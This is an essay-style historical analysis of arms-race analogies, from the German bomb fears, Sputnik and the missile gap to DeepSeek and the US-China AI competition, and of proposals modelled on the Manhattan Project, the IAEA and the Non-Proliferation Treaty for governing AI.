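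Popp and colleagues think that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. They think Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if a well-organised project had begun by the middle of 1940, though even then success was very unlikely. In October 1941, a perfectly informed spy could have told Roosevelt that Germany was not building a bomb, but could not have promised that it would not start, because the army had not yet withdrawn and Speer had not yet made his choice.

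The Allies had no such spy. Preston (2017) describes how they pieced together fragments from many sources, and argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them on. Some fragments were reassuring. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by physicists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals for the British in the early years and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, saw a German paper which suggested that its authors were far behind, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance. A cautious official had to allow for that, since the Allies were hiding their own project.

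The uncertainty ended in November 1944, when an American mission that followed the Allied armies found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

### Why the work continued

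Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos to make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. Once he saw how long the Americans were taking, he doubted that Germany could be ahead. He stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

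Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the bomb project when he left. In the *Rotblat Account*, written some 40 years later, he recalls that they most often cited curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to leave decisions about the bomb to others. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so colleagues who might have agreed with him did not hear them. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to recall the exact words, and one dinner remark is weak evidence of American policy.

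Fear of a German bomb led the Americans to start their project, but it cannot explain why they finished it. The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, eight months after Goudsmit's discovery. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to making a weapon that the United States would use first, and a change of target from Germany to Japan. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had grown so large and expensive that nobody would seriously have considered stopping it.

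### Two comparisons for Sputnik

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on 26 August 1957, and launched Sputnik on 4 October. The satellite alarmed the American public, but was less of a surprise to President Dwight Eisenhower. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, he said that a Soviet satellite was "not anything I haven't been worrying about for three years or more". His concern was the evidence it gave about Soviet missiles.

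*History of Science and American Science Policy* (Wang and Oreskes, 2008) presents rival historical analogies from two American physicists. Isidor Rabi, who chaired a committee that advised the White House on science, told Eisenhower that the Soviets could pass the United States just as Americans had caught up with Europe and surpassed it within 20 to 30 years. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, said the country had lost a battle "more important and greater than Pearl Harbor".

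| | Rabi | Teller |
|---|---|---|
| Source | America's overtaking of European science in the early twentieth century | Japan's attack of December 1941 |
| What Sputnik was a sign of | A broad and lasting rise of Soviet science | An immediate military danger |
| Policy it implied | More federal money for basic research and education | A massive build-up of thermonuclear weapons |
| What would have to be true | Soviet science was advancing in most fields | The Soviets had, or would soon have, the means to strike first |

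Sputnik was not enough evidence to show which of them was right. It proved that Soviet engineers could build a very powerful rocket, but not how advanced the country was in chemistry or computing, or how many missiles it had. Wang and Oreskes fault both men for ignoring large differences between the periods. Soviet successes in space turned out to be exceptions, and by the mid-1960s visiting American scientists had concluded that central planning was holding back Soviet technology as a whole. Rabi could not have foreseen all of this in 1957, but he relied on his own experience of American science rather than comparing the two cases.

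The United States did some of what each man wanted, giving students more financial help and starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Rabi's policy was the safer bet, because training scientists is useful even if a rival's science stagnates, whereas much of the value of extra hydrogen bombs depends on the rival's strength.

The historian A. Hunter Dupree tried to use the past more carefully. In 1959 Congress considered creating a Department of Science and Technology in answer to Sputnik, and asked him to testify. He concluded from the record of earlier scientists in government, including Roosevelt's wartime adviser Vannevar Bush, that the flexible advisory system around the president would work better than a new department. The proposal failed, though Wang and Oreskes find little evidence that his testimony was the reason.

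### The missile gap

In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of December 1957, the CIA (1957) and the other American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 ICBMs one year after that, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ones.

They moved these dates back over the next two years, but not nearly far enough. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a CIA study that compares the February 1960 estimate with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

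| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, at a time when the United States had about 40 ICBMs in service. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst at the RAND Corporation who had believed in the gap, later recalled a 1961 estimate of exactly four Soviet missiles. Four is the right number, but according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the September estimate was still somewhat too high and analysts had to lower it again.

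Monitoring test flights gave the analysts good evidence that the missile worked, but they had almost none about how many the Soviets had built. They acknowledged this in a 1960 report in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, writing that an exhaustive re-examination had found no operational launch site beyond the test range. They inferred mass production from the time since the first tests, the generally good results and the growing number of firings. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this inference by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

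In 1958, the Soviets apparently decided to deploy only a few of their large, unwieldy missiles and concentrate on better ones. Some CIA analysts noticed that the evidence did not fit a big programme. From American experience, they calculated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, whose activity should have been visible. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not photographed most of the country.

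That reply had some merit. Suppose there were 20 launch sites scattered at random, and the planes had photographed a tenth of the places where a site might be. The chance of missing every site would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the planes had photographed half of those places, the chance would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the failure to find any sites became decisive as coverage grew. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

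Self-interest made the overestimate of Soviet missiles worse but does not fully explain it. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, generally gave the highest figures. But the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money and had reason to doubt its numbers, still expected in 1960 that the Soviets would have about 50 missiles by the middle of 1961, more than ten times the true number.

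### Did imagined races cause real build-ups?

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that brilliant Americans twice raced against a rival who was not racing. They say the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies secrets to steal, and that the missile programme hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to decide how to answer a reported attack. They do not say that every race is a mistake, but they advise gathering intelligence vigorously and judging it soberly before starting one.

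The causal claim is strongest for the beginning of the bomb project. Without the fear of Hitler, it is hard to imagine Szilard and other refugees pressing a government for such a weapon, or a country at war spending so much on an unproven idea. The project cost about 0.4 percent of US output in 1944.

The argument is weaker for missiles. Eisenhower had given the American ICBM the highest national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, partly because of accurate reports that the Soviets were developing one too. The later error concerned how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, so it could have changed the size and speed of the American programme but not its existence. If belief in the gap had been the main cause of the build-up, the correction of September 1961 should have slowed it. Instead, the United States deployed 1,000 missiles of a new type, the Minuteman, by 1967. As with the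 bomb, other motives kept the work going once the original reason had gone. This suggests that a government should expect a sprint to outlast its justification, which is a different lesson from Belfield and Ruhl's.

### The case for racing on a small chance

Critics can reply that this view suffers from hindsight bias, because it judges people by what they learned afterwards. Belfield and Ruhl concede much of this, writing that the American scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given how little intelligence they had about the Nazi programme.

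Nobody needed to think a German bomb likely in order to justify the Manhattan Project. Let p be the chance that Germany would get the bomb first if the Allies held back, L the harm that would follow, r the share of that harm the project would prevent, and C everything the project cost, including any new dangers it created. The project was worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

If a German monopoly would have been 100 times as bad as the whole cost of the project, and having a bomb too would have prevented half of that harm, then any chance of a German bomb above 2 percent was enough to justify the project. People who remembered what Hitler had already done could reasonably put the harm far higher than that. Even Popp and colleagues, who think the threat was never real, do not rule out that a determined German project begun in 1940 could have succeeded.

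The formula also explains why Rotblat could be right both to join and to leave. By December 1944 p was close to zero, so the possibility of a German victory in the race could no longer justify working on the bomb. Anyone who wanted to continue needed another reason, such as ending the war with Japan, and had to defend it separately.

The argument's weak point is C. If C counts only money, a large enough L will justify any effort. Belfield and Ruhl's case rests on the other harms, above all an earlier and more dangerous nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, which hardly anyone could have estimated in 1942. The argument also assumes that racing is the best use of the effort. In the late 1950s, finding out how many missiles the Soviets had was a cheaper way to reduce the danger. Yet Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, after Soviet protests and while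 he hoped for an arms agreement. Waiting for better information is less attractive when it may arrive too late. In 1942 nobody knew how to get it, whereas by 1960 the satellites were nearly ready.

### Rivals that were real

Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which Americans overestimated a rival, but Americans have also underestimated one. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty* that American intelligence had thought 1953 the earliest probable date. In 1944 the United States had correctly judged that Germany would not have a bomb in time, but after the war it dismantled much of the organisation that had reached that judgement. The analysts who remained had so little information from inside the Soviet Union that they often relied on historical analogy, extrapolating from the American and German projects.

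The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's leaders did not admit to the programme until 1992.

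Both sides of the debate can use this case. The United States had a real rival, which its unilateral restraint did not stop. But Soviet officials seem to have believed, at least in part, that the Americans were cheating too, so an imagined race led them to build up their arsenal. The small-chance argument would have justified that build-up. Even when a rival is real, racing may not be the right response. Few people think Americans would have been safer in the 1970s with their own anthrax arsenal, since they could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

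These famous cases cannot show which error is more common, because people remember the surprises and forget the estimates that were about right. To find out how often each error occurs, a historian would have to compare every official estimate of a rival's weapons programmes over some period with what later emerged.

### DeepSeek and the AI race

On 26 January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in a single day. DeepSeek said that training an earlier model, V3, had cost $5.6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were thought to spend.

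Soon afterwards, Huw Roberts examined the comparison with Sputnik in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* and found few meaningful parallels. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of hardware, staff and experiments. The company had trained its models on American chips acquired before export controls covered them in October 2023, and its founder said access to chips was its biggest problem. Roberts argued that a real Sputnik moment would mean China had surpassed the United States, either by using AI better across its economy or by finding a different route to advanced systems.

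Sputnik itself only half meets that standard, because the Soviets reached orbit first but the Americans had more missiles within four years. DeepSeek resembles Sputnik in one respect that Roberts's definition excludes, which is that many people took an impressive achievement as proof of an overall lead that did not exist. But Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 came four months after OpenAI released a preview of its own reasoning model.

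Nearly two years later, in December 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. But they are some months behind the strongest public American models, and the leading American companies have better ones that they have not released. This is evidence against both popular analogies. The Sputnik analogy implied that China had leapt ahead, which it has not. But China is only a few months behind, much closer than Germany was in 1942 or the Soviet Union, with its four launchers, was in 1961, so critics cannot dismiss its capabilities as another missile gap.

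Outsiders can also measure those capabilities better than the CIA could count missiles, since anyone can download an open model and test it. Belfield and Ruhl cite the researcher Missy Cummings's warning that AI advances are easy to fake. Her warning applies much more to a staged demonstration or a secret system than to a model that thousands of people run on their own computers.

China's aims are harder to establish. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales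 pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones pull ahead. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In 2024 opponents of a Californian safety bill argued that it would give China the lead.

The article argues that this story misrepresents what China wants. The government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards general AI, and the state has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American competitors.

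Many people who promoted the race stood to gain contracts, weaker regulation or investment returns. As with the Air Force's missile estimates, this is a reason to check their claims but does not refute them. Official plans are also imperfect evidence. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and his successors falsely denied having biological weapons. A published strategy that leaves out AGI shows what a government is willing to say it wants, so where it puts its chips and engineers is better evidence of its aims.

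Part of the dispute is about the word "race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two comparable rivals to both be increasing military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget, so the article concludes that no arms race existed. The Pentagon's AI funding requests then grew by roughly 30 percent a year between 2021 and 2024, according to Transformer. This growth still does not meet Wallace's test, which covers total military spending. But the definition excludes most of what people now mean by an AI race, because private companies do most of the spending and are not building weapons.

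### The facts that a race analogy needs

Someone who cites these episodes for or against an AI sprint is making claims about the rival that the history cannot supply.

| Claim | Historical warning | Evidence needed about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rival wants the same thing | The Soviets chose to build few early missiles | What the Chinese state and companies are devoting chips, money and staff to |
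| The rival could get there soon | Germany had too little uranium, heavy water and time | Tests of Chinese models, and how many advanced chips their developers can obtain |
| Coming second would be disastrous | America's four-year monopoly on the bomb did not bring it lasting dominance | Whether a lead of some months gives a lasting advantage |
| Hurrying would help | Soviet spies copied American work on the bomb | How quickly rivals copy new methods, and what developers leave out in order to go faster |

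The third claim is the most influential in Washington. Transformer describes how officials in the Biden administration came to believe that whoever first built AGI would gain a decisive and permanent advantage. The atomic monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, which is evidence against assuming this of any new technology. AI could still be different if a lead of a few months grows instead of shrinking, for example because the leading system speeds up research on its successor. People who make this argument should be able to show signs that this is happening.

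*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that the mere belief in a race could lead armed forces to use AI systems before testing them properly. Its example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition around the rotors. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that skipping tests can be deadly but not how often a race leads people to skip them.

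## The Manhattan Project and nuclear control as models for AI policy

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb often want to copy part of the bomb's history. Some want a state project like the one that built it, and some want an inspectorate like the one that tries to stop its spread. Others want AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as the bomb's makers supposedly did before they tested it. These proposals depend on different facts, so one can fail without weakening the others.

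### Copying the Manhattan Project

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. In particular, it asked for Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others.

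A year later President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

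Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found that phrases like "a new Manhattan Project" were rare in American books until the Soviet Union fell. By 2013, somebody was calling for one almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity or nutritional supplements. Wellerstein objected that most people who make these calls mean only a big government investment, whereas secrecy shaped the original project more than anything else did. During the war, the project's security staff would have visited anyone who publicly campaigned for an American atomic bomb.

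Secrecy also kept the project away from Congress. Vannevar Bush warned Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. Roosevelt therefore paid for the early work from his discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. In June 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans, and most of them did not know what they were making.

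The Genesis Mission differs from the Manhattan Project in its funding, oversight and goals. In seven places, Trump's order makes the work depend on available appropriations. This wording is routine for an executive order, but it means that the mission has to compete for money like any other programme. The order also requires a yearly progress report and rules about who will own the inventions. The mission has at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from nuclear fusion to semiconductors, instead of one product. The Department of Energy wants to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). Everyone at the test site in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, but no single moment will show that research has become twice as productive.

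According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Washington owned the Manhattan Project but will be "a mere tenant" in the Genesis Mission, dependent on Californian technology companies. This somewhat overstates the dependence, because the Department of Energy will also contribute its own supercomputers and datasets. But the government does not own the leading AI models the way it owned the bomb and the factories that made it.

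### The same proposal for climate change

Climate researchers faced a similar proposal in 2005, when Hillary Clinton, the columnist Thomas Friedman and others wanted a crash research programme for clean energy. Yang and Oppenheimer (2007) replied in *A “Manhattan Project” for climate change?* that the budget might be about right but the way of working was wrong.

Their argument is about who buys the product. The wartime government was the only customer for the bomb, so its price hardly mattered. Companies worked under cost-plus contracts, in which the government paid all their costs and a fee on top. In contrast, millions of firms and households would have to choose a cleaner fuel when they could go on buying coal and oil. Subsidised research may well produce such a fuel, but it doesn't give them a reason to switch.

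Yang and Oppenheimer put this in terms of two market failures. Companies do too little research of any kind, and they have little reason to adopt clean technology because polluters do not pay for the damage they cause. Research funding helps with only the first problem. A tax or a limit on emissions makes polluting expensive, which creates demand for clean technology, and that demand leads to more research. In the 1970s, high oil prices similarly led to rapid improvements in energy efficiency.

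The United States had already tried a crash programme for energy in 1980, when Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to reduce dependence on imported oil. Senator J. Bennett Johnston predicted that historians would rank its achievements with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Oil prices then fell, private demand for the fuels vanished, and the government abolished the programme. South Africa's synthetic fuels industry survived, but the government controlled it and bought most of its output. The contrast supports the view that a guaranteed buyer determines whether such a programme survives, although South Africa also faced an oil embargo, which gave it a reason to pay almost any price.

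Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, call the Manhattan and Apollo programmes "misleading models" for climate policy. They recommend other American and British programmes that supported technology as better precedents.

Yang and Oppenheimer's broader argument that governments are bad at picking winners was less convincing. The U.S.-China Commission found that Chinese state support, though wasteful, had given the country's battery and electric car makers a clear advantage. Those companies sell to ordinary customers, so their success doesn't support the wartime model, but it does suggest that a government can successfully choose a technology as long as people want to buy the result.

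### Why AI is a different case again

The climate argument does not transfer directly to AI, because AI has plenty of willing customers.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–1945 | Clean energy | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The US government alone | Millions of firms and households | Firms, households and governments |
| Demand without state help | None | Weak while polluting is free | Strong |
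| Sign of success | One explosion | Lower emissions across the economy | No agreed test |
| Who runs the work | The state, through contractors | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies |
| Scrutiny by Congress | Almost none | Ordinary budgets and laws | Ordinary budgets and laws |

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that AI's main developers, intellectual property and investment are all private, and that it is too late for a government to monopolise the technology. In 1942, by contrast, work on the atomic bomb could not have succeeded without the state. A government that starts an AI project today has to explain what it would add to the work companies already fund.

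A government could add security, or computing power for research that earns no profit. Yang and Oppenheimer's second market failure may also apply. If an AI system harms people who neither made nor bought it, the developer bears only part of the loss and has too little reason to prevent it. A safety standard might correct this, but money for faster development would not. On this reasoning, the market is more likely to neglect AI's safety than its power, which is nearly the opposite of what the Manhattan Project comparison suggests.

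Defenders of the comparison can point out that the Manhattan Project, like advanced AI, depended on very expensive plant, which many people overlook. By Wellerstein's figures, Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the project's spending, while about 80 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. The AI equivalent is data centres full of chips. Giving AI a DX rating would therefore follow the precedent fairly closely, since the bomb project also had a high priority for scarce supplies. But the rating would help only where supplies are short and AI companies cannot outbid other buyers, and it could be used without a Manhattan Project for AI.

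The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" AGI, as if it were a single object like a bomb. An article in Lawfare traces this idea of a "wonder weapon" to the Manhattan Project framing, and argues that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology, useful throughout the economy. If so, a country's advantage would depend on how widely and how well it uses AI, as well as on who builds it first. This is also a forecast and could be wrong. But the comparison with the bomb assumes that AGI would work like a weapon, which is the point in dispute, so the commissioners needed a separate argument for it.

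People who like the analogy also disagree about its lesson. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) rejects the idea of a mad, state-sponsored dash. It argues that the real lessons were the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China is now applying them. Talent certainly mattered, and much of it had fled Europe. But steady funding fits the national laboratories that grew out of the project better than the project itself, which spent most of its money in about three years.

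In October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze argued more broadly in *Against historic normalization* that people frightened by the present choose historical stories with a tolerable ending. They mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima, and they remember that the superpowers managed the arms race. Tooze thinks this comforts them and makes the present look less new than it is. He thinks AI differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in its political economy, because lenders and shareholders are paying for AI in the hope of profit. His colleague observed that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might.

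The point about finance is a good one. Investors who stand to lose a fortune will resist a halt in a way that no one did in 1944. But the Manhattan Project outlasted its original purpose without shareholders. Tooze's claim about comfort is weaker, because many people use the nuclear comparison to alarm their audience. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* makes the opposite complaint to Tooze's, that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the slower disaster that would follow the explosions.

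Gibbons finds the comparison useful for considering who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. The heads of a few AI companies likewise make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons notes that the harm from AI would come through users who put a released model to malicious use, whereas nuclear weapons are not released to the public. The similarity is enough to raise the question of whether one person should hold such power. But a legislator would need to know what boards, regulators and courts can already do to stop a release before answering it, and that can't be learned from the nuclear case.

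### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for the most capable AI systems, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many others have suggested the same. The agency's current work, inspecting nuclear material in most countries, is an encouraging precedent. But governments took about 25 years to reach that arrangement, and their first and boldest attempt failed.

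In March 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a version of the plan that added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The negotiations were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

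*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars interpret this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility between the powers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that rivals will see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way.

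The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much more modest institution. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under its statute, it was supposed to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to make sure that countries did not use its help for military purposes. At first its inspectors could visit only projects that the agency had assisted or that governments had chosen to place under its supervision. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

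General inspection began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament.

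A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" that mentions only the inspectors leaves out most of this history. The agency was 13 years old before a treaty gave it the power to inspect everything in a member country, and that power never extended to the countries with nuclear weapons. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect only the countries that are behind in AI, because the two leaders would be exempt.

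The proposals also tend to leave out the promotion of nuclear power, though countries accepted inspectors partly because they wanted reactors. Supplying reactors could also help a country build a bomb. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Anyone designing an AI agency has to decide what it would offer countries in return for inspection, and whether the offer would spread the dangerous capability. Some scholars have addressed this problem, including O'Keefe, whose "Chips for Peace" plan Hatz describes. Under the plan, which is modelled on Eisenhower's, a group of countries would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out.

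Several works in Hatz's review argue that an agreement on AI is harder to reach because the world has had no shared shock like Hiroshima. That may be true, but the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima, so a shock is not enough. Boudreaux and colleagues explain the later success better. In their view, the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They think the leading AI powers do not yet share such an interest. One treaty is too little evidence to be sure that this was the decisive cause, but people can look for the same conditions in relations between Washington and Beijing.

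### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Inspection also worked as well as it did because of the bomb's physical properties. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. Producing them takes large, unusual plants, which few countries could build in 1957. The materials are radioactive, so instruments can detect them, and inspectors can weigh them. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture, and checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material for gaps of about that size.

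*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because researchers who study what happens inside a model do not yet have a measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

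| What inspectors relied on | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, which few companies make but very many buy |
| Few builders | A handful of states in 1957 | Private companies in several countries |
| Signs they could detect | Radiation and large, unusual plants | Large data centres, which look alike whatever they are doing |
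| Difficulty of copying | Every bomb needs new material | A trained model is a file that people can copy |

The first row is the strongest basis for an AI version. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. They acknowledge that a chip is harder to find than uranium because it gives off no radiation, and that controls on chips may no longer matter much once somebody releases a trained model. Baker is more hopeful, and thinks verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than verifying past nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

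These arguments now depend on whether inspectors can count chips and find out what the chips are doing, rather than on a general likeness between AI and the bomb. Engineers can test this without settling how similar the two technologies are. The nuclear record also shows that inspectors can miss hidden sites. Iraq was a member of the treaty and accepted inspections, yet it ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s. Inspectors, who had been visiting the sites that Iraq declared, uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

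In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building an international system. The nuclear industry also offers precedents for domestic governance, and these depend less on relations between great powers. Hatz describes proposals to make AI developers show in advance that particular risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear plant operators must, and to adapt the special insurance and liability rules for nuclear accidents to AI. However, engineers can use long experience with similar parts to estimate how often a pump or valve fails, while developers of a new AI system have much less evidence to work from.

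### Three in a million

According to a popular story, Manhattan Project physicists calculated that their first test had a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and went ahead. Some people tell the story to show how reckless scientists can be, and others to shame AI companies, which have published no such calculation.

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a group of physicists in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen, because the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could produce it.

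Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They assumed that the nuclei would react about as readily as possible, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains. They did not give a probability, but said that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable.

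The number appeared in print in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's work in Chicago. By Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of disaster proved to be more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Three in a million was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, not a probability calculated from the physics. Compton had told the story without a number in his 1956 memoir, where he wrote that the bomb must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea.

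Bethe rejected the figure in 1976. He wrote that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was simply impossible. He was right about the physics, but a careful person in 1945 could still have given the disaster a probability above zero, because physicists make mistakes. If a correct calculation rules out ignition, then

P(ignition) = P(the calculation is wrong) × P(ignition, if it is wrong)

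If there were one chance in 1,000 of a serious error, and one chance in 300 that such an error concealed a real danger, the combined chance would be about three in a million. These inputs are invented and the 1946 report contains nothing of the kind, so this calculation is not the origin of Compton's number. Serious errors did occur in related work. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

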